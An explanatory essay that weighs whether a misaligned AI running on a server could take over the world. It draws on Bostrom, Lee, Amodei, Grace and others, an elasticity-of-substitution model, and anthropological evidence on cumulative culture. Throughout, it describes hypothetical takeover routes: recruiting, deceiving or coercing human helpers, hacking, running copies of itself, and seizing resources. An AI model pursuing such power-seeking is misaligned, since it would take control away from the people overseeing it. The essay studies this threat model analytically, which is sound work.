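# Whether a misaligned AI needs a body, time and other agents' help to gain power

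## The question and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's resources and humans cannot reverse it. Whether one could happen depends partly on what goals AI systems will have and partly on whether systems with hostile goals could win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently intelligent machine could win. Critics reply that power takes more than intelligence, and that a machine would lack a body, time to learn how the world works, people to carry out its plans, and freedom from rivals.

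A hypothetical program runs on a server and can only send and receive data. It thinks better than any human, has goals that its developers would reject, and aims to control the world.

On one view, a misaligned AI running on a server will probably get what it wants, because it can use data to move money, operate machines and reach people who can do physical work for it. Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, argued that the feature to fear in a machine is extreme intelligence, which the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, lacks, and that the robot's strength and armour are irrelevant. A human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet humans number several billion and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand. Bostrom lists "cognitive superpowers", including hacking and social manipulation, through which an AI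 could turn intelligence into power. If he and Armstrong are right, starting on a server would put the AI at a disadvantage but probably wouldn't stop it from gaining power.

On the other view, the program gets stuck. It depends on others for anything physical, and it can learn some of what it needs to know only through experiments, which can't be rushed. People refuse to help or ask awkward questions, and governments and companies, which have AI systems of their own, have a head start. Someone can hold this view without thinking that AI will stay stupid. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, written for Understanding AI in late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, which he calls the weak superintelligence thesis. He rejects the strong thesis, that a single system will master so many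 tasks so quickly that it can take over the world.

The disagreement is about one step of a longer argument. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a critical article on Bostrom, summarises him as arguing that AI progress will produce minds that can improve themselves, that repeated self-improvement will produce a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence would have the capacity to drive humanity extinct and might form the goal of doing so. The case of the program on the server assumes the intelligence and the bad goal. The remaining question is whether being very intelligent would give the program the capacity to cause extinction.

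### AI agents, misalignment, takeover and decisive advantage

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. A system that receives an objective and works towards it for a day, choosing its own steps, is clearly an agent, while a chess engine that evaluates one position on request barely qualifies. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A misaligned agent need not be malicious, since it might seek control of the world only because control is useful for some other purpose.

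The most important condition in the definition of takeover is that humans cannot reverse it. A program that seized a power grid for a week and then lost it would not meet this condition, even though it would have caused a disaster. A takeover can happen without violence or deaths, and it can involve more than one AI.

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. This differs from AI takeover, and either could occur without the other. A state could hold such an advantage, or an AI could hold one and never use it. Control could also pass from humans to a large population of AI systems, none of which dominates the rest. The distinction matters for Lee's argument because he predicts many specialised AIs instead of one super-AI and treats that as the reason nobody takes over. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*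 states the disputed claim more broadly, saying that if superhuman systems with bad goals arrive on the scale one should expect, they could together take control of the future from humans. If that is the right version to test, one would have to show both that no single system will dominate and that the many systems will not mostly have bad goals, or will check one another if they do.

Bostrom defines "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. If those domains include persuasion and military strategy, then a superintelligence is superhuman at both by definition, which answers much of the question of whether it could recruit helpers or outmanoeuvre armies without any evidence. It seems fairer to read "very intelligent" as a claim about how well a system reasons and learns, and to leave open how much it can get done.

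### Lee's five reasons from 2014

Lee first answered Bostrom in an article for the news site Vox in August 2014, the same month as Armstrong's piece. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reported his five reasons, which contain most of the later debate in brief.

He began with practical experience, arguing that most of the information needed to solve hard problems is not written down anywhere. A brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese, he wrote, would never become fluent, because fluency takes contact with Chinese speakers. Language models have since undermined this example, since they write fluent Chinese and learned most of it from text. The general claim is more plausible. Plenty of useful knowledge is tacit, meaning that practitioners have it but have not written it down, and the success of language models with Chinese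 does not show that a machine could learn to run a chip factory by reading.

Lee's next reason was that machines depend on humans for energy, raw materials and repair. He argued that having robots do this work leads to an infinite regress, because robots able to service all the world's machines would be fantastically complex and would need still more robots to service them. As stated, this seems too strong, since human societies also consist of fantastically complex members who need constant care, and they avoid the regress by looking after one another. Lee's better point is that living things developed this ability starting from the cell, a simple unit that copies itself, and today's robots have nothing like it. This may make machines depend on humans for a long time, but it doesn't make the dependence logically necessary.

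Lee also doubted that scientists could emulate a human brain in software, because small errors in modelling each neuron would compound as errors in a weather simulation do. This objection concerns one way a superintelligence might be created, and does not affect what the program on the server could do once it was running.

Of Lee's reasons, later writers have argued most over the one about power among people. Lee wrote that relationships matter more than intelligence for getting power. He illustrated this with a picture of five American presidents and observed that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. He argued that any plausible plan for taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and he saw no reason to think a computer would be better than a human scientist at enlisting them "for an evil plot". The argument combines a claim about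 how many people a plan needs with a claim about how good a machine would be at recruiting them, and evidence against either would weaken the conclusion. Lee's wording also assumes that these people would know what they were joining.

Finally, Lee argued that intelligence will lose value as it becomes abundant, and that naturally limited things such as land, energy and minerals will then be the most valuable resources. That sounds right for a world where everybody has access to similar AI, but it applies less to a world where one system is far ahead of the rest.

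### Four limits

These reasons, together with what Lee and others have added since, contain four separate limits. The limits tend to appear together. One way to separate them is to imagine removing one and see which obstacles the program still faces.

**No body.** The program has no actuator of its own. An actuator is anything through which an agent changes the physical world, such as a motor, a machine or a hired person. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that for physical work an AI must either use robots or get people to work for it. A warehouse full of obedient robots would remove this limit, but the robots would still have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish.

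**Slow feedback.** Some knowledge comes only from acting and watching the result. Lee's example is Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. In a 2023 interview, Lee put this objection to Bostrom, who answered that a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty and so need little testing, just as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. They disagree about how much testing time intelligence saves, though neither claims that it saves all or none.

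An AI's **need for helpers** overlaps with its lack of a body but goes beyond it, because people also have tacit knowledge, legal standing, keys, signatures and colleagues who trust them. A robot in the same room would have none of these. Lee holds that people will not want to help unless they understand what the work is and why somebody wants it. The AI's way around this limit is recruitment, which here means getting people to act for it by persuasion, payment, deception or threat.

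**Capable opponents** are the only one of the four limits that depends on someone objecting to the program's plans. The strength of this limit depends on how able the program is relative to its opponents, so a program that becomes twice as able gains little if they do too. Lee argues that militaries and defence contractors know a great deal about making weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI. A commenter on his Understanding AI article added that any such AI would face competition from other AIs under human direction.

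The limits also make one another worse. A program that lacks some knowledge and can't get it from its own experiments has to ask people for it. A reply in the same discussion points out that if several employees of one company start getting oddly specific questions from a stranger, the company will probably notice. The program's need for helpers would then have alerted an opponent.

### What counts as help

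"Without cooperation" is a slippery phrase, because another agent can contribute to a plan in quite different ways.

| Who contributes | What they know | What the AI needs | What "without cooperation" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing ally | The real aim | Something to offer, and a reason to trust it | Nobody who understands the aim takes part |
| Paid contractor | The task, but not its purpose | Money, and a task that looks ordinary | Nobody sells it labour or goods |
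| Deceived person | A false purpose | A story that survives checking | Nobody believes it |
| Coerced person | Enough to object | A credible threat, and a way to see whether they obey | Nobody gives in |
| Copy of the same AI | Whatever the original knew | Computing power | The program works as a single instance |

Lee's remark about enlisting thousands of people for an evil plot is an argument about willing allies, and it may well be correct about them. It does not apply to a plan in which a few hundred contractors each do a dull and lawful job. A writer who says that an AI could take over "without human cooperation" may have that plan in mind, so two people can disagree about the claim even if they expect the same events. Clark's example belongs in the contractor row. He describes a glove that records the wearer's touch and hand position, and imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear such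 gloves, perform tasks under its live guidance, and generate data for it as they work.

The kinds of help also fail in different ways. A contractor who never wonders what the work is for poses no risk to the AI until someone else works it out. Deception fails when someone checks what the AI told them. Coercion is probably the most fragile, since the victim already knows that something is wrong and has a strong reason to report it.

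Copies of the AI differ from other helpers because they need no persuading and would not report it to the police. One reader of Lee's article imagined millions of them dividing up tasks, working around the clock, and paying or persuading people to do physical work for them. The reply in the thread was that a million fast AIs could certainly design a rocket sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Copies add thinking, which the AI on the server already had plenty of. A copy is also not certain to be on the original's side. If the original wants the world to contain more of something, its copy wants that too, but if the original wants control for itself, each copy wants control for itself, and they are rivals.

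### Three outcomes

People who ask whether an AI could "defeat" humanity may mean any of three things, which make very different demands on the AI.

Serious damage is the easiest outcome for an AI to achieve. The AI has to succeed only once, at one weak point, and doesn't have to survive afterward. Opponents who respond the next day are too late to undo the damage. Individuals and small groups have done serious damage throughout history without coming close to ruling the world, so evidence that an AI could cause a catastrophe is weak evidence that it could take over.

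To keep control, an AI would have to withstand repeated attempts to remove it, and the people who run the power stations could stop running them. Still, dependence on people does not rule out lasting control, because every human government depends on the people it governs. Lee accepts a version of this. In a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society through humans who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, and that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thought, and hoped, that the humans would not put up with it, which is an objection about obedience rather than the AI's lack of a body.

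Causing human extinction and surviving it requires the most of an AI. It would lose all the human help in the table at once, along with its human opponents. What remained would have to be self-sufficient AI, a milestone Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says that self-sufficiency seems to be a requirement for AIs to carry out full extinction. But this is a requirement only for an AI that needs to go on existing. Lack of self-sufficiency would not stop an AI that was indifferent to its own survival or mistaken about what it needed.

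A limit can therefore block one of these outcomes and leave another open. As long as an AI needs human repair crews, it cannot survive human extinction. That need also gives the crews some leverage against an AI that wants lasting control, but it hardly matters to one that wants to do immediate damage. Slow feedback is a serious obstacle to a plan that needs a new technology, but much less of an obstacle to one that uses tools already in use. The sources do not always separate the outcomes either. The claim that AI Impacts examines is about control over the future, while the summary of Bostrom in *Don't worry about superintelligence* is about extinction. Lee's point about energy and repair answers the extinction claim much better than the control claim.

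## What it means for intelligence to be the binding constraint

If the program on the server could make up for its missing body, time and helpers by thinking harder, none of the four limits would matter. Few people explicitly claim that it could, but that claim is easy to confuse with similar-sounding ones that are much easier to defend.

The weakest claim is that intelligence is necessary, and nobody in the debate denies it. An agent that cannot plan will not take over the world, whatever machinery it owns. A stronger claim is that more intelligence always helps. It often does, but extra intelligence won't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Even where it helps, each addition may help less than the last. A general who keeps getting cleverer may keep getting more out of the same hundred soldiers and still be unable to garrison a continent.

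The other limits would disappear only if enough intelligence could make up for a lack of everything else. The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, called a version of this claim "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking power holds progress back. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly had no doubt that a very capable AI could speed up science, and denied only that intelligence is enough. His argument leaves open whether a clever enough program could get somebody to build the collider.

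### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a way to make the question more precise. Economists use "marginal returns" to mean the extra output from adding a little more labour or land. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale.

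An input is the binding constraint when having more of it would raise achievement most and having more of the other inputs would add little. Which input this is depends on how much of each the agent already has. Pilots are the binding constraint for an air force with idle planes, but only until every plane has a pilot. Similarly, a shortage of intelligence could be holding back human science today, while an AI with plenty of intelligence could be held back by something else.

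Amodei guesses at five factors that limit progress when intelligence is very high. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond. Another is the need for data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so intrinsically complex that even with enormously more computing power, we could predict them only slightly further ahead. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Finally, physical laws set limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

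He wrote this list with an aligned AI in mind, one that would not want to break laws or harm people, and set the misaligned case aside. The human constraints are weaker for a misaligned AI. It could ignore rules that work only because people choose to obey them, but locks, police and colleagues who refuse to sign things would still hold it back. The other factors apply to a misaligned AI as much as to an aligned one, although a misaligned AI may need to know less because it doesn't have to make its results safe.

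Amodei also gives reasons to think that intelligence is scarce in biology. A small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are also often cheap. He concludes that having many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more. This seems a sensible way to look for a binding constraint, and it could be tried in other fields, but his evidence is about adding researchers to a world that already has laboratories, and the program on the server has none.

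Amodei expects some of the limits on what intelligence can do to loosen with time. An AI might develop test-tube methods for answering questions that now require live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. He expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first and then increasingly to work around the other factors, although some, such as physical laws, can't be overcome. He also expects AI to help make better AI, but thinks diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people might expect. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that it is hard to be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or circumvented. That's fair, but being unable to rule out a shortcut is not much evidence that a misaligned AI would find one, or find it before somebody switched it off.

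### A formula for thinking and doing

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can stand in for another:

Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)P^r)^(1/r)

Y is what the agent achieves, C is its cognition, and P is its physical inputs, such as machines, materials and manual labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to cognition, and r sets how easily cognition can replace physical inputs. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r. A higher elasticity means easier replacement. The formula is undefined at r = 0, so economists use its limit there, Y = C^a × P^(1 − a).

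Suppose a = 0.5 and the agent starts with C = P = 1, so that Y = 1. Now let C grow while P stays the same. If r is negative, C^r shrinks towards zero, so the first term vanishes and Y approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/r) × P. If r is zero or more, Y has no ceiling.

| Elasticity | r | Y when C = 10 | Y when C = 1,000 | Y when C = 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
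| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 95.8 | about 42,000 | none |

With ten times the cognition, the agent achieves between 1.8 and 3.6 times as much, depending on the row, and slightly noisy data would make it hard to tell which row is right. With a million times the cognition, the same rows give 2 times and 42,000 times as much. Two people who agree about everything AI has done so far can therefore make very different forecasts because they disagree slightly about the elasticity.

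The formula also shows that physical inputs become the binding constraint as cognition, C, grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, one more unit of cognition adds as much as one more unit of physical input at the start. When C reaches 10, the unit of physical input adds a hundred times as much as the unit of cognition.

However, a ceiling can be high. If cognition has a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ceilings in the top two rows rise from 2 and 16 to 10 and 10,000. Anyone who argues that thinking and doing are complements (an elasticity below 1) still has to say how much the agent can achieve before reaching the ceiling.

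A takeover also depends on how the program compares with its opponents. Suppose a government has a thousand units of both inputs, so that its Y is 1,000 in every row, while the program has one unit of P. At an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.8, the program can never catch up by adding cognition alone. At an elasticity of 1, it draws level when its cognition reaches a million, and at 1.25 it needs only about 16,000. But the ceiling is proportional to P, so a program limited by it has a strong reason to acquire more physical inputs. If achieving twice as much lets it double its machines and money, it can use those to double them again. The formula describes what an agent can do with its inputs at one moment, so a low ceiling at the start doesn't show that the ceiling will stay low.

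Kelly doubted that intelligence can expand without limit, and asked what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate the limits in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. They measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. They assumed that training a future model would take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, which suggests that software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Human learning is also wasteful, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit brains into bodies. Allowing for this, they estimated that software improvements alone could increase effective compute by a factor of about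 10^13.

That figure depends on several guesses, and a thousand times the effective compute may produce much less than a thousand times the useful thought. Even after a heavy discount, cognition could increase enormously. The physical limits on thinking are probably too distant to protect anyone. But if the elasticity is 0.5, 10^13 times as much cognition gets the agent only to 2.

### What the elasticity might be

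Economists have applied this kind of formula to AI, but they have little evidence for choosing the number. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector and argue that the two are complements. They use "effector" for anything physical that affects the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, and once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing. Food, for instance, needs a cook and a recipe, and Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much people enjoy eating.

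This is persuasive when the effectors and the task are both fixed. An excavator can dig only so many holes in a day, however skilled its operator is. But its owner can also rent it out, or use it to build something that earns enough to buy another, and a program trying to gain power would look for moves like these.

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence outputs. They instead use the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing, where 0.6 is the middle of the range. With equal weights, 0.6 would put the ceiling in the example above at about 2.8. They also point out that the computer revolution, at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though computing power was growing rapidly. That fits their view, but it would also fit a world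 in which the computers of the time could do only a few kinds of thinking.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI systems doing AI research could cause explosive improvement in software with a fixed supply of chips. In their model, research takes cognitive labour and computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, an explosion is possible even if new ideas get somewhat harder to find. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

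They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that labs minimise their costs, so a lab will use more computing power per researcher when computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers. The size of that shift shows how easily one replaces the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that the two are strong substitutes.

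They then assumed that raw computing power matters less than the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

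The data are too thin to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for how much computing power the labs used for research, so they took a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, if only by about one standard error. With the equal weights used earlier, an elasticity of 0.89 would put the ceiling at roughly 300, so even this bottleneck would allow a great deal of progress.

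Whitfill and Wu's estimates also concern how an AI could become smarter, not what it could do to the world afterwards. AI research experiments run on chips, unlike factories and armies. If the elasticity in a lab were well above 1, C might grow very fast, but we would learn little about how well C replaces P.

Later theoretical work examines possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power that labs use for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, and treats a shortage of any of these, or of human labour, as something that could slow self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when AI can do only some of the tasks. Even unlimited computing power can raise capacity only to L/(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the amount of human labour,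 s is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is an elasticity below 1.

At an elasticity of 0.5, this ceiling is 4 times the human labour if AI can do half the tasks, 100 times if it can do 90%, and 10,000 times if it can do 99%. For an AI near its ceiling, learning to do a new kind of task helps more than doing the old ones faster. If something similar holds outside research, the few tasks the AI still needs people for could matter more than the thousands it does very well.

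The elasticity may change, because it reflects the methods people use now. A simulation good enough to replace a physical test, for example, would let cognition do work that used to need a laboratory. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could raise the elasticity over time by turning physical tasks into virtual ones. An AI that invented such methods would move down the rows of the table. But inventing them takes time and usually some testing, so thinking might be a poor substitute for physical inputs over a week and a good one over twenty years. A hostile AI would have only the time before it was stopped to develop them.

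### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to framing the question in terms of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), they divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They use the distinction to argue against the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their thesis as the claim that there is a long causal chain between increases in AI capability and effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy the technology.

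In the formula, capability is C, power is closer to Y, and humans currently own nearly all of P. This helps explain why a system could pass every exam and still be unable to open a door. It also suggests that we could stay safe by limiting what AI systems can access, even as they become more capable.

The obvious reply is that a capable agent can use its capability to get power. Amodei makes this argument in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, without addressing Narayanan and Kapoor. He imagines a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who divide their efforts among software, cyber operations, technology, relationship building and statecraft. He thinks this country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. Lacking bodies might not stop it, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

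His supporting comparison with human countries is weaker than it looks. He says people have reasonably worried about countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union taking over, so they should worry about a much smarter country. But those countries had territory, factories and millions of soldiers, so they are evidence of what capable people can do with large physical resources. The dispute is over whether a country made only of minds could get such resources.

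Another reply is that an AI might not have to seize physical inputs, because people might put it in charge of them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle, and that it is unclear what role brain power will have once machines replace it too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will supervise, but supervising is itself cognitive work, and people would be tempted to use an AI that did it better and more cheaply. Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. They gave the AI that access because it was capable, but they can still take the work back, so this is far from a takeover.

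## Whether human power comes from individual intelligence

Humans once lacked physical resources too. Their distant ancestors had no metal, money or machines and were weaker than many of the animals around them, yet people now control most of the world's land. Many writers infer that something more intelligent than humans would dominate humans in turn. The argument goes like this:

1. Humans dominate all other animals.
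2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. If intelligence gave humans power over other animals, greater intelligence would give an AI power over humans.
4. So an AI more intelligent than humans would dominate them.

In *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who say an AI can do little over the internet without a robot body are making the same mistake an observer would have made about early humans. He imagines the world before humans had tools, when predators had claws, prey had shells, and no species was winning. An observer would have seen no threat in a creature with soft fingers that could not cut stone without steel and had no way to make steel. The idea that this creature would one day edit DNA would have sounded ridiculous, and an observer used to the pace of evolution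 would have expected it to need millions of years to fly.

He has a similar answer for people who say that success takes more than intelligence. He says that charisma comes from the brain, and that humans had to invent guns and money. By "intelligence" he means whatever allowed humans to produce these things, which is much more than being good at exams.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that minds and guns are unrelated sources of power. But most people who own a gun could not have invented one, and many inventors never got rich. Yudkowsky's examples show what our species achieved over thousands of years, so they are weaker evidence of what one mind could do.

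The first chapter of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is called "Humanity's Special Power". Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, lists some of the questions the chapter covers, including what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical ceiling. Even if machines can become much smarter and the ceiling is far away, the argument works only if human power comes from the kind of intelligence that they would have more of.

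### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's list of cognitive superpowers, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, is more specific about how intelligence could become power. The writer Holden Karnofsky summarises the list in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). The same year, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman responded to each superpower in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*.

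| Superpower | What an AI could do with it | Barak and Edelman's response |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Design better AI systems | If progress comes mainly from more computing power, better software can achieve only so much |
| Strategizing | Make better plans than humans can and avoid detection | The world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans |
| Social manipulation | Manipulate human psychology | Being much cleverer than a dog hardly helps in getting it to part with a bone |
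| Hacking | Break into software across the world | This is a job for engineers, not leaders |
| Technology research | Develop cheap weapons that overpower armies | Scientists do this, and they do not run countries |
| Economic productivity | Make a vast fortune quickly | AI may replace workers and middle managers without leading companies |

The responses about jobs seem weak against a misaligned AI. An AI that could break into an army's computers would not need to be appointed general. But the list combines two kinds of ability. One exceptional hacker can get into a system that nobody else could, whereas new weapons and vast fortunes usually come from large organisations that draw on what earlier generations learned. An AI could therefore be better at research than any individual but much worse at it than a country.

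### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts critique of the case for AI risk, thinks it is wrong to credit human success to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water might take Alice a whole day of hard work, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob also benefits from better coordination through global banking and instant messaging, while Alice has at best an occasional meeting of several tribes.

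The comparison changes the century as well as the person, so it may be better to compare people in the same society. Grace thinks that geniuses today live much like everyone else. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is far too little to buy control of a government. Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish army's cognitive tests of recruits. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, but the chief executives earned three times as much. Mayors and members of parliament also scored above average, so intelligence probably helps people get power, but it is far from the main reason some people have more power than others.

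Grace doubts that humans are too similar to one another for us to learn about AI from this evidence. In chess, about 2,000 Elo rating points separate the best players from the worst, while estimates of the gap between amateur play and random moves run from 400 to 2,800. The range of human skill is therefore large compared with the gap between amateurs and random play. This answers the objection for chess, but nobody has an Elo scale for gaining power, and the comparison does not show how much better than the best human it is possible to be.

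Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs. It took that long even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. Grace argues that people confuse what a human can do with what a society can do, an error of a factor of about a hundred thousand, when they imagine, as they often do, that an AI somewhat smarter than a human would quickly have technology somewhat better than ours. An AI twice as smart as any person would earn a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but it would not have technology twice as good.

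She allows for exceptions where progress depends on the few most capable people. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, humanity can't solve a ten however many people try. The first AI to solve one would surpass the best human and all of humanity at the same moment. So a single AI would be most dangerous if taking over depended on one insight that no human can reach, and much less dangerous if taking over were like building the atomic bomb, which needed hard physics and then a huge amount of construction.

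### Cumulative culture

Anthropologists have studied what happens when capable people lose access to what a society knows. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a party of 27 Americans who set out in 1854 to look for a canal route across Panama. Their leader, Isaac Strain, ignored advice from the local Cuna people. The men were experienced in the wilderness, but when their fishhook broke they could not make another that worked. They fired guns to signal to one another, but nobody heard because high-pitched sounds carry badly through forest. The Cuna used drums for this reason. The men also ate poisonous plants and a toxic toad. Six of them died before a British survey team arrived with Cuna canoes and guides.

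Monkeys do well in forests with much smaller brains than humans have. Henrich argues that humans depend on cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it. After enough generations, people have tools and methods that none of them could have worked out in a lifetime, often without knowing why they work. For example, traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents a terrible disease called pellagra, but the cooks told interviewers that adding it was just their custom.

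Individual intelligence can even do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that small amounts of cyanide, which people can't taste, do serious harm over time. A clever cook who found a quicker recipe that tasted just as good might slowly poison the whole family.

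Other expeditions ran into trouble like that of Strain's party. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at a creek in Australia where the Yandruwandha people seemed to thrive. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that needs careful preparation, but both explorers later died. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, recounts in a profile of Henrich that Sir John Franklin died in the Arctic with 128 officers and crew. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers* uses cases like these to teach students why cultural knowledge is important.

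Stories of lost explorers leave out the ones who learned quickly and walked home, so we can't use them to estimate how often intelligence is enough. Strain's men might also have done better if they had listened to the Cuna. Still, the cases are good evidence that ordinary human intelligence could not replace local knowledge in the time available. They are weaker evidence about a much greater intelligence, which might have worked out how to make a fishhook. Strain's surviving men got out of the forest without becoming any smarter, because people with the right knowledge and equipment rescued them.

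The history of science fits the same pattern. Barak and Edelman write that Newton's advantage over Archimedes was being born later, when he could build on more of other people's work. They estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, while human brains stayed about the same as those of hunter-gatherers. Changes in the brain therefore can't explain the increase. But differences between brains may still explain why chimpanzees never had a scientific revolution, and we can't tell from a period of constant brainpower what would happen if brainpower rose.

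Henrich points out that several people often make the same breakthrough at about the same time, as happened with calculus, radio and natural selection. This could be true even if, as Amodei observes, a small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so its invention did not depend on Newton in particular, though it may have required someone nearly as good.

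### How much intelligence culture needs

Cumulative culture still depends on individual intelligence. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) cites evidence that it appears only once individuals pass certain thresholds of problem-solving ability. The paper also finds that social learning takes hold reliably only at intermediate levels of ability, because the least capable agents give one another cues too unreliable to be worth copying, while the most capable hardly need to copy. If that holds for AI, a sufficiently capable system might need to learn less from others than humans do, at least in an environment that is simple relative to its abilities.

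Chimpanzees seem to be below the threshold. Stewart-Williams notes in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that using twigs to get termites out of mounds was the high point of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago and still is. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between chimpanzees and humans in understanding and technology is therefore a jump from zero to one, which can't happen again. An AI would enter a world whose inhabitants already have language and science.

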